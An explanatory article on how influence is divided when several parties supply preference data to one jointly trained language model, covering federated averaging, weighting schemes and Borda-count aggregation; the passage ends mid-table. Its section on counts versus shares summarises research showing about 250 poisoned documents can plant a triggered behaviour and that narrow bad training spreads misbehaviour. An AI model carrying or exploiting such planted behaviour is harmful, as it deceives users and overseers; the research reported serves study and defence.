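# Who Controls a Jointly Trained Model When Influence Follows Data Volume

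## Training one model on many parties' preferences

A language model first learns to predict text. It can then continue a prompt in many ways, some of them useless or offensive, so developers use preference training to adjust its responses to match what people prefer. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

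Several companies, countries, hospitals or user groups can supply preference data to the same model, and their outlooks may differ. Each counts as one party, however many people it includes. A party's volume is the number of comparisons it supplies. By default, parties usually have influence in proportion to their volume, often without anyone having chosen that rule.

### From comparisons to responses

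A comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a record of which response someone preferred. Developers typically use a large set of comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

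If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50 percent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(gap) over all comparisons, where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps matter.

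The formula gives each response a single score. When two people choose opposite responses to the same prompt, no reward model can fit both choices, and the fitted gap between the two scores falls between the gaps that each person's choices would have produced alone. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) states that a single reward function averages out conflicting preferences, such as those between people who want helpfulness and people who want caution.

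The model that users actually talk to is the policy. Developers train it to produce responses that score well, but they also penalise it for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, because a policy that chases scores without restraint tends to find odd responses that the reward model overrates. The strength of the penalty is a number called beta (β). Training looks for the policy π that maximises

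average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best policy has a simple form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Beta controls how strongly the policy favors a response with a slightly higher score. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, the policy gives the higher-scored one 73 percent of the time at a beta of 1, and more than 99.99 percent of the time at a beta of 0.1. With a low beta, users therefore almost always see the response the reward model scores higher, even when its lead is modest.

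Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford course text, connects the result to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

### Three points at which parties can be combined

The simplest arrangement is to pool the raw comparisons. Every party sends its data to one server, which fits one reward model to the lot. Write nₖ for the volume of party k, n for the total, and Lₖ for the average loss on party k's comparisons. The loss that the server minimises is then

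L = (n₁/n) L₁ + (n₂/n) L₂ + … = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Lₖ

The fractions nₖ/n come from counting every comparison once. They apply unless the server's operator deliberately changes them by multiplying each of party k's comparisons by a suitable factor.

Many parties cannot hand over their data, for legal or commercial reasons. Federated learning lets them train together anyway. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with mobile phones in mind, and their algorithm, federated averaging, combines the parties at the level of model parameters. In each round the server sends out the current model. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and returns the changed parameters θₖ. The server then computes the next shared model:

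θ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ

If each participant takes one gradient descent step on its full dataset, this average gives the same update as one step of pooled training, because the weighted sum of the local gradients is the gradient of the pooled loss. Federated averaging reduces communication by letting participants take many local steps between rounds. The result then no longer exactly matches pooled training, although the weights in the formula stay the same.

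Pooled and federated training can produce models that differ greatly in how well they adapt to each client. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 clients in four equal groups, which disagreed about whether responses should be elementary or PhD-level and whether they should be humorous. The experiment trained one reward model on the pooled comparisons and another by federated averaging, with the same number of updates. Both predicted the clients' choices with about 50 percent accuracy, no better than chance. After each client trained its copy for ten more steps on its own data, accuracy rose to 93 percent for the federated copies but only 52 percent for the pooled ones.

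Kim and colleagues also made the groups unequal, with 30 clients who wanted elementary responses and 10 who wanted PhD-level ones. The pooled model's accuracy before any local training rose to about 60 percent. That is close to the 62.5 percent a model would get by always choosing the level the 30 wanted and guessing on humour, so the average probably rose because the model matched the 30 more often and the 10 less often.

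In federated averaging, the server's code sets each client's weight explicitly, but papers differ on what the weights should be. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its share of the data, nₖ/n. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the weights add up to 1. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* presents as the standard setting an objective that adds up the clients' average losses without weights. Read literally, this objective counts a client with a hundred comparisons as heavily as one with a hundred thousand.

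Parties can also stay apart for longer and meet only at the scores. Each party keeps a reward model of its own, the policy produces candidate responses, every party scores them, and the server merges the scores into one reward:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(x, y)

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested this design with countries as the parties, on 2,554 survey questions about politics, media, religion and similar subjects. Its baseline is an average that weights every country equally. *APPA* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The server collects one reward per group for each response and trains the policy on the combined rewards.

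A plain average of scores gives every party the same weight regardless of data volume, unless the server sets different weights. A party with little data will have a less accurate reward model, but its scores still count as much as anyone's. The scale of the scores does affect influence, because a party whose reward model spreads its scores over twice the range of another's has twice the influence on the average. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), a prototype in which each client fits its own Bradley–Terry reward model, deals with this by having every client subtract its mean score and divide by its standard deviation before it answers the server.

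### Five parties and three weighting schemes

An invented example makes the alternatives concrete. Five parties, A to E, train one model on a million comparisons between them.

| Party | Comparisons | Data-proportional weight | Per-party weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480,000 | 48% | 20% |
| B | 240,000 | 24% | 20% |
| C | 160,000 | 16% | 20% |
| D | 80,000 | 8% | 20% |
| E | 40,000 | 4% | 20% |

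Data-proportional weighting sets each party's weight to its share of the total volume:

wₖ = nₖ / n

Per-party weighting ignores volume. With K parties,

wₖ = 1 / K

Capped weighting lets weight grow with volume up to a ceiling of c comparisons and no further:

wₖ = min(nₖ, c) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, c)

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1 after the ceiling has reduced some of them. The other two schemes are special cases of this one. With a ceiling of 480,000 or more, no party in the example has its count reduced, so the weights are data-proportional. With a ceiling of 40,000 or less, every party counts for the same c comparisons and has a weight of 20 percent. A ceiling between these values is a compromise between the two columns of the table.

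All three formulas give declared weights, the weights that the joint project's rules assign. They also determine how much a single comparison counts. One of E's comparisons counts as much as one of A's under data-proportional weighting, but twelve times as much under per-party weighting, because E and A each get 20 percent of the weight and E has a twelfth as many comparisons.

### Who trains this way

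Preference training across separate parties exists mostly as research prototypes. Wu and colleagues built two early ones, FedBis and FedBiscuit. In FedBis, each client trains a small model that picks the better of two responses, and the server averages these selectors into one. In FedBiscuit, the server sorts clients with similar preferences into groups of nearly equal size and trains one selector for each group, and the selectors decide by majority vote. The survey *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) describes another variant, FedRLHF, in which the feedback and reward function stay with the client and the parties combine their policies instead. The survey also warns that when the parties' aims differ, a single global evaluator may be wrong for every one of them.

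Hospitals have more experience with joint training, though their models diagnose or predict rather than converse. Members of a hospital consortium can hold very different amounts of data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) uses a benchmark of seven medical collaborations, each with two to six institutions. In the skin-image collaboration, one centre holds 9,930 training images, or 53.4 percent, and the smallest holds 351. Malkani's experiments show that under some rules for combining updates, a centre that large determines the result alone. Data can be spread much more evenly in larger consortia. In the 49-hospital federation in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), the largest member has 5.5 percent of the hospital stays.

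Multinational model projects are now under way in Europe. OpenEuroLLM (2026) is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres that develops open multilingual language models. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint laboratory that Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes as pooling public computing capacity and private investment. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, EFAI starts with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Pooling computers and money is different from pooling preferences, but a shared model meant for the public of seven countries will still need preference comparisons. The partners will then have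 to decide how to weight them or accept whatever weights the data volumes produce.

A company that trains alone faces the same choice, because some of its annotators produce more than others. Kim and colleagues use a real-world dataset of 144,502 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which came from just 34 annotators who differed in volume and taste. Stanford's course textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* has a chapter on the problem. Its slides, *Whose Preferences?*, give the example of an AI assistant that learns to help reviewers at a large conference from reviews written by 5,000 of them. If the developers train the reference model on all past reviews, reviewers who wrote more have more influence, and they tend to be senior researchers, people at leading institutions and native English speakers. The slides call this volume-weighted aggregation. The alternative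 they give is equal-weight aggregation, in which the developers build a reference model for each reviewer and average the models with equal weights. People who contribute more data can therefore gain influence through the reference model as well as through the comparisons.

Stanford rates volume weighting as low in variance but high in bias towards the status quo, and equal per-party weighting as the reverse. The five-party example shows how large the difference in variance can be. Suppose that all five parties agreed, so that each comparison was an equally noisy measurement of the same quantity. The variance of the weighted estimate would be proportional to Σₖ wₖ²/nₖ, which is one in 1,000,000 for data-proportional weights and one in 500,000 for per-party weights. Per-party weighting would therefore lose as much precision as discarding half the data. This is a serious argument for weighting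 by volume, but it assumes that the parties agree. Where they disagree, there is no single quantity to measure, and more data from A shows more exactly what A prefers.

Suppose a user asks the joint model whether to stop taking a medicine that has unpleasant side effects. A and E prefer a response that sets out the considerations, while B, C and D prefer one that sends the user to a doctor. The first response leads by 52 percent to 48 under data-proportional weighting, but the second leads by 60 to 40 under per-party weighting. The comparisons and the people who made them are the same in both cases, so only the weighting changes which response leads.

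## Why share of the data differs from weight in training

In one simple case, training applies the weights that a joint project declares. Suppose each party computes a single gradient step on its whole dataset, and the server averages the five steps using those weights. If A has a declared weight of 48 percent, and its step would raise some parameter by 1 while the other parties' steps would leave it unchanged, the averaged step raises the parameter by 0.48. Each party moves the model in proportion to its declared weight, so its effective weight equals its declared weight.

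Federated averaging lets the parties take many training steps between exchanges, and a party's share of the data can then differ greatly from its weight in training. The two can also differ in pooled training, where the parties exchange nothing.

### Parties that take more steps

In the original version of federated averaging, each party makes a fixed number of passes over its own data before the server averages the results, so a party with more data takes more steps. If every party makes one pass in batches of 32 comparisons, A takes 15,000 steps per round and E takes 1,250.

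Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out where such training ends up. A party's update is the sum of its steps, so A's update tends to be much longer than E's before the server applies any weights. The server then multiplies each update by the party's declared weight, and A's size counts a second time. If party k has declared weight pₖ and takes τₖ steps per round, its effective weight is

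wₖ = pₖτₖ / Σⱼ pⱼτⱼ

Training minimises Σₖ wₖLₖ, or at least reaches a point where small changes no longer reduce it, instead of minimising the declared objective Σₖ pₖLₖ. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch objective inconsistency.

When the number of passes over the data is fixed, each party's training steps are proportional to its data volume. Assigning weights in proportion to volume therefore makes the effective weights proportional to volume squared, while assigning equal weights makes them proportional to volume. The table applies the formula to the five parties and adds a scheme capped at 160,000 comparisons.

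| Party | Data-proportional, declared | Data-proportional, effective | Per-party, declared | Per-party, effective | Capped, declared | Capped, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 71.6% | 20% | 48% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| B | 24% | 17.9% | 20% | 24% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| C | 16% | 8.0% | 20% | 16% | 26.7% | 17.2% |
| D | 8% | 2.0% | 20% | 8% | 13.3% | 4.3% |
| E | 4% | 0.5% | 20% | 4% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

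A project could announce equal weights and still end up with the data-proportional weights it meant to avoid. The ceiling is supposed to hold A to the same weight as B and C, but A still ends up with more than half of the effective weight.

A model with a single parameter x shows the mechanism. Party k's loss is ½(x − eₖ)², where eₖ is the party's preferred value of x, which is 1 for A and 0 for everyone else. Each step with a small learning rate η moves x by η(eₖ − x), so τₖ steps move it by roughly ητₖ(eₖ − x). The shared model stops moving when the weighted updates cancel out, which happens at x = 0.48 if each party takes one step and at x = 0.716 if each makes one full pass over its data.

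This holds only if the learning rate is small. If every party trained until it reached its own favourite value, A's extra steps would add nothing, and the average would be 0.48 again. The squared weights are therefore the limit for short rounds with small steps, and longer rounds in this example give a value between 0.48 and 0.716. The general theorem also assumes that the losses are smooth, that gradient noise is limited, and that the parties' gradients differ only by a limited amount. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent and some common variants, each with its own version of the formula, but Wang and colleagues left adaptive optimisers to future work. Developers usually fine-tune language models with adaptive optimisers; Kim and colleagues, for example, used AdamW for their federated reward models. For preference training, the table is therefore a better guide to the direction of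 the distortion than to its size.

The distortion disappears if all parties take the same number of steps with the same local method, or if their losses are identical. The second exception doesn't help much here, because parties with identical losses have nothing to dispute.

In the correction that Wang and colleagues named FedNova, the server divides each party's update by the number of steps that produced it, averages the results with the declared weights, and multiplies by a common factor so that the model still moves a reasonable distance. A's 15,000 steps then count as one average step, as do E's 1,250. Without this division, the server could equalize the effective weights only by declaring very unequal ones, with 4.2 percent for A and 50 percent for E.

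Wang and colleagues tested the correction on image classification with 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. It raised accuracy from 60.7 to 66.3 percent with plain gradient descent, and from 65.3 to 73.3 percent with momentum, a variant that carries over part of each previous step. Images have correct labels, so higher accuracy made the better-balanced model an improvement. Where parties disagree about preferences, the same correction would shift influence from A to the others, and A might not consider that an improvement.

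A server can also fix the number of steps. Kim and colleagues had every client take exactly 30 per round. Parties with fast machines then have to wait for parties with slow ones. Some projects might instead fix the length of a round in hours, but then a party whose machines run twice as fast gets twice the weight for the same data. A party that misses half the rounds also loses about half its influence unless the server compensates.

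### Shares by subject

Pooling the raw comparisons removes the problem of local steps, since one server takes them all. It leaves another one. People ask a model about particular subjects, and the parties rarely cover those subjects in the same proportions. If fₖ is the fraction of party k's comparisons that concern a subject, the party's weight on that subject is

wₖfₖ / Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ

Suppose that E, which has 4 percent of all the data, is a network of addiction clinics, and that 60 percent of its comparisons are about alcohol, against 1 percent of everyone else's. E then supplies 24,000 of the 33,600 comparisons on alcohol. If E prefers responses that urge heavy drinkers to stop, and the other four prefer responses that help them cut down, the comparisons on alcohol favor E's preference by 71 percent to 29.

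Per-party weighting would raise E's weight on alcohol further, to 94 percent, because each of its comparisons would count for more. Federated training with data-proportional weights and uncorrected local steps would instead lower E's weight to 23 percent and raise A's to 55 percent, although A has only 4,800 comparisons on the subject. So which side leads on alcohol can depend on a technical setting that nobody in the project thought of as a voting rule.

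Language can divide a dataset in the same way. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a website where the public compares models' responses, and measured how often the ranking of two models reversed between groups of prompts. The five most disputed pairs had reversal rates of 42 to 47 percent, and the split was typically between English prompts and prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. A party that supplied most of the Polish comparisons could shape the model's Polish responses far more than its total volume of data would suggest.

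The formula treats each subject as if the model learned it separately, but the model uses the same parameters for every subject. E's comparisons about alcohol may therefore affect answers about gambling, and A's comparisons about everything else may affect answers about alcohol. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model to reproduce the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely related the topics were, as politics and trust in institutions are.

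Some of the carry-over is much harder to foresee. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model to support coastal American sports teams and another to support southern ones, then asked both about politics. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but both trained copies occasionally answered 1. They also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original answered 5. Both copies shifted in these ways, so they do not seem to have simply adopted the politics of each region's fans.

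A model may also carry the wrong part of a preference over to new subjects. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) trained models on choices in which a deep value always accompanied a superficial preference, then separated the two. Every model tended to follow the superficial preference. The perfect pairing was a deliberate worst case, but the result suggests that E's alcohol data might teach the model a stern tone on other subjects without teaching it any concern about addiction. Although E's share of the alcohol comparisons is a reasonable guide to how the model will talk about alcohol, it is a poor guide to how the model will talk about gambling.

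### When a count matters more than a share

For some behaviours, the proportion of the data hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added a fixed number of altered documents to the training text of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to instil a narrow behaviour at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The team also found that the number of altered examples mattered, rather than their share, when it fine-tuned models that were already trained.

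Preferences probably do not all work like this. If they did, shares would be irrelevant, and E's 40,000 comparisons would be enough, as would everyone else's. The behaviours in these experiments appeared only after a specific cue that the ordinary text did not contain, so nothing else in the training data taught the model to respond differently to that cue. With broad values, such as how cautious or how blunt a response should be, every party's comparisons are relevant, and the parties contradict each other. If 250 comparisons are the only ones that address a question, they are unanimous whatever the size of the dataset, but if 25,000 others favour the opposite answer, they are only about 1 percent of the comparisons on that question.

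Adding other data can even strengthen a narrow effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that a fixed set of altered examples had a stronger effect as the number of ordinary examples grew.

Experiments on broader changes in behaviour do show that share matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies how a model trained on bad answers in one field starts to behave badly in others. The researchers kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Mild misbehaviour in other fields appeared once 25 percent of the health examples were wrong, but with computer code it took 75 percent. The remaining examples were correct answers in the same field, so they directly counteracted the bad ones. Unrelated data seems to have a weaker effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated conversations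 into similar training, and the misbehaviour persisted, becoming at most slightly less likely.

These experiments used harmful or incorrect answers, and a legitimate disagreement between parties may behave somewhat differently. Still, the results are consistent with the calculation for alcohol. A's 480,000 comparisons substantially offset E's influence only if many of them concern the question on which A and E disagree.

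The order of the training data also affects its influence. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code, 2 percent as many, almost eliminated the misbehaviour a model had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A project that trains on one party's data after another's, or admits a new party near the end, may therefore give the last party much more influence than its volume of data implies. Shuffling the pooled data avoids this.

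### Repeated and uninformative comparisons

Volume counts records, but some records change the model much more than others. Under the loss −log σ(gap), one comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. If the model rates the two responses equally, that force is 0.5. If it already predicts the recorded choice with 95 percent confidence, the force is 0.05, a tenth as much. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation makes a preferred response more likely when the model underestimates how often the data favour it, and less likely when the model overestimates this.

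A party that likes the starting model as it is will therefore have little effect on training at first, however many comparisons it supplies. But as soon as another party's data begin to change the model, it fits the first party's comparisons less well, and those comparisons then do more to counteract the change.

Exact copies add weight without adding information. Suppose A's 480,000 records are really 48,000 judgements that a faulty export saved ten times each. A then has only slightly more evidence about its preferences than E has about its own, but A still has 48 percent of the weight in the loss. If an engineer deletes the copies, A's share drops to 8.5 percent. Routine data cleaning can therefore shift more influence than most disputed changes to the weighting rules. A party might also copy its data on purpose.

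Deleting repeats is sometimes wrong, though. If ten of A's members separately judged the same pair of responses and agreed, their ten identical records are ten pieces of evidence about what A's members prefer. Whoever cleans the data needs to know whether each record came from a separate judgement, and parties can easily lose that information when they remove annotators' identities.

Many comparisons also have no bearing on the values in dispute. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on subjects like immigration, abortion and climate change during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, shaped those stances most. With one set of example conversations, a model's probability of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When the team later applied direct preference optimisation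 with a standard dataset, neutrality fell by only 10 to 13 points on the three subjects.

Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets usually express much the same values. One may be clearer or more complete, but they take similar positions. When the team built pairs that differed sharply in their values, preference training did change the model's stances. A party could therefore supply half a million comparisons about clarity and have almost no effect on what the model says about immigration, while a party that supplied only examples for the earlier stage could have a large effect.

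Developers can give several preference datasets equal nominal weight by dividing each one's total loss by its size. But according to *AutoMixAlign* (2025), the model may still concentrate on the datasets that are easier to learn and neglect the harder ones. A party with subtle preferences could therefore have less influence than a party with simple ones.

### Measured effects of a group's share

Few studies have directly measured how a model's behaviour changes with one group's share of the preference data, and most of them used small models. Their results do not show a linear relationship between share and behaviour.

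When Kim and colleagues made their simulated groups unequal, two groups of 15 clients wanted elementary responses and two groups of 5 wanted PhD-level ones. In each pair, one group wanted humour and the other did not. Before any client adapted the shared reward model to its own data, the model predicted one large group's choices with 98 percent accuracy and one small group's with only about 10 percent. The well-predicted group, which wanted elementary, humorous responses, made up 37.5 percent of the clients. Its 98 percent accuracy means that the model nearly always chose the humorous response, although the clients were split 20 to 20 on humour.

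Even with ten clients in each group, accuracy ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent. The groups with the lowest and highest accuracy had opposite preferences on both questions, so any gain for one was a loss for the other. All clients took the same number of local steps, which rules out the distortion that FedNova corrects. Chance may have played a part, since each round drew only five of the 40 clients and the last few draws could have favored one group over another of the same size.

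The length of joint training also mattered. With the unequal groups, average accuracy after ten steps of local adaptation was 62 percent following 200 rounds of joint training and 91 percent following 400. The larger groups still had their advantage in the data, but longer training made it easier for the smaller groups to undo it on their own copies of the model, provided they were allowed to keep copies.

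A model can also move away from a minority's preferences during training. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses under direct preference optimisation. The gap grew for examples of the majority's preferences. For the minority's examples it was negative, meaning that the model scored the rejected response higher, and it became more negative as training went on. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in theory, a model trained without a penalty for departing from the reference model always chooses whichever of two responses the majority prefers, however small that majority is.

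How much this matters depends on how much the groups' ratings differ. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different social groups. Emotional awareness improved 5.0 percentage points more in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.7 points more with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. For toxicity, women's ratings produced a 3.4-point larger improvement than men's. These comparisons replaced one group's ratings entirely with another's, so a modest change in shares would presumably have had a smaller effect.

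Even rules designed to protect small groups can fail when those groups supply too little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested a method that fits a separate reward model to each group and then trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. The minority needed about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With less, its reward model was too inaccurate for the protection to work.

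That threshold probably reflects a shortage of comparisons more than a low share, so E's 4 percent may be less of a problem than it looks. The error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use for each group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's own number of comparisons and does not depend on other groups' volumes. By that measure, E's reward model would be about three and a half times less precise than A's. With 40,000 comparisons it might still be precise enough, whereas a party with 4 percent of a thousand comparisons would have only 40 to learn from.

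## How pooled comparisons settle a disagreement

When the parties disagree, which response ranks highest depends both on their effective weights and on how a reward model turns conflicting comparisons into a single set of scores. This step follows a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in the eighteenth century.

### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda score is the percentage of comparisons that favour it over another response, averaged over all the other responses. In an example from their proof, 60 percent of comparisons favour X over Y, 60 percent favour X over Z, and 90 percent favour Y over Z. X scores 60, Y scores 65 (the average of 40 and 90), and Z scores 25. The reward model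 therefore ranks Y first, although a majority prefers X to each of the others.

The theorem concerns a single prompt and assumes that the compared pairs are drawn uniformly at random, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score without affecting the others. It does not require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that favour y. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

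Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y, z)

where both sums run over the responses other than y. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y if it meets every rival once, and the right side is the number the data show. The fit thus matches each response's average win rate, even when it cannot match every pair.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if y were also compared with itself and tied, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)), summed over all responses z. This function is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher r. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to calculate tournament results.

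It is easy to see where the parties enter. If they all compare the same pairs equally often, P(y, z) is the weighted average of the parties' own shares, and so

Borda(y) = Σₖ wₖ Bordaₖ(y)

Each party has its own Borda scores, and pooling takes their weighted average. Under data-proportional weighting, A's scores count twelve times as much as E's. The reward model's input doesn't include which party a comparison came from.

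Real reward models don't meet these assumptions, because their data are limited and they use the same parameters to score different responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on artificial data and found that its scores still followed the Borda count closely.

Another experiment resembled a merger of two parties with equal volumes. Half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful, and half recorded which was less harmful. The test set had 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot, with one safe and one harmful reply in each pair. A reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply in 52.4 percent of pairs, and one trained only on harmlessness preferred it in 3.7 percent. The model trained on both preferred it in 25.1 percent, close to the midpoint.

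On ordinary questions, however, the pooled model scored much closer to the helpfulness model than to the harmlessness model. It picked the more helpful reply 68.2 percent of the time, against 72.6 percent for the helpfulness model and 49.5 percent for the harmlessness model. Comparisons about harm probably contain little information about which of two harmless replies is more useful, so they did little to counteract the helpfulness comparisons. Similarly, a party whose comparisons split evenly on a question supports both sides equally, so the other parties decide the result. If B, C and D were all split evenly and A disagreed with E, A's response would win 72 percent of the comparisons.

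### Two responses: the larger side wins

When a prompt has only two candidate responses, each response's Borda score is the total weight of those who prefer it, so the rule is weighted majority. In the medicine example, the response that sets out the considerations, which A and E prefer, wins by 52 to 48 over the one that sends the user to a doctor.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they like responses that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of the users come from high-income families, most comparisons favour leaving the grant out, and the chatbot learns to mention it less. That saves most users a small inconvenience, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

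Comparisons record which response someone prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 20. Users would gain 3.2 units on average, yet training would still remove the information.

A better method of fitting the comparisons could not solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In one, half the people gain 3 units from a response and half lose 1, so it helps them on average. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it harms them on average. The comparisons split 50–50 in both, so no method that sees only comparisons can tell the populations apart. E's comparisons likewise have the same weight whether E finds a response slightly irritating or thinks it will kill patients.

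### More responses: a majority may not be enough

Suppose the developers add a third response to the medicine question, which sets out the considerations and then advises the user to see a doctor. A and E still like the response with only the considerations best, followed by the combined response. B, C and D like the combined response best, followed by the one that only advises seeing a doctor.

| Response | Against considerations | Against combined | Against doctor | Borda score |
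|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations | – | 52% | 52% | 52 |
| Combined | 48% | – | 100% | 74 |
| Doctor | 48% | 0% | – | 24 |

The combined response wins easily, although 52 percent of the comparisons favour the considerations alone over it. A and E could decide the outcome between two responses but not among three. Many people would welcome this result, since every party ranks the combined response first or second. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to reward broadly acceptable responses and penalise polarising ones. Critics object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

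A party needs a larger share to be a dictator when there are more responses. Let a party have weight w, and let there be m responses. A ranking gives a response one point for each response below it, which orders responses in the same way as the percentages. The worst case for the party is that everyone else ranks its favourite last and puts its second choice first. Its favourite then gets w(m − 1) points, all of them from the party itself. Its second choice gets w(m − 2) from the party and (1 − w)(m − 1) from the others. The favourite wins if

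w(m − 1) > w(m − 2) + (1 − w)(m − 1)

which simplifies to w > (m − 1)/m.

The same calculation shows when a party can defeat a response that all the others rank first. The party needs a weight above 1/m, and the others must all rank its favourite second.

| Candidate responses | Weight above which a party is a dictator | Weight above which a party can defeat the others' shared favourite |
|---|---|---|
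| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 26 | 96.2% | 3.8% |

With a weight of 48 percent, A is never a dictator. But uncorrected local steps can raise its effective weight to as much as 71.6 percent, which would make it a dictator when there are two or three responses to choose from, though not four. E is a dictator on alcohol in the same cases, because it has about 71 percent of the comparisons on that subject. When there are 26 responses, even E's usual weight of 4 percent can occasionally defeat a response that the other four all rank first. E has to rank that response last to do this, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its dislike.

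These thresholds assume that all of a party's own comparisons agree. When there are two responses and A has 71.6 percent of the weight, A's usual preference can still lose if more than about 30 percent of A's comparisons go against it.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This lowers the dictator threshold. The reward model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, a voting rule called the Copeland rule. Under this rule, a party with more than half the weight is a dictator however many responses there are, because its favourite beats every rival. In the medicine example, the considerations would win even against the combined response.

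Keeping only the majority's choice also makes small changes in weight matter less, unless they change who has a majority. Kurz, Mayer and Napel compared voting rules for committees with unequal votes in *Weighted Committee Games* (2017) and found that decisions can be much more sensitive to the weights under Borda than under Copeland. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) extends measures of voting power to committee decisions with more than two options.

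### How beta turns shares into behaviour

How often the higher-scored response appears depends on beta, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

Take two responses, with a share p of the comparisons favouring one of them. The fitted gap between their scores is log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

odds in the policy = odds in the reference model × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

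If the reference model gives both responses equally often, only the last factor matters.

| Share of comparisons | How often the response appears at beta 1 | At beta 0.1 | At beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
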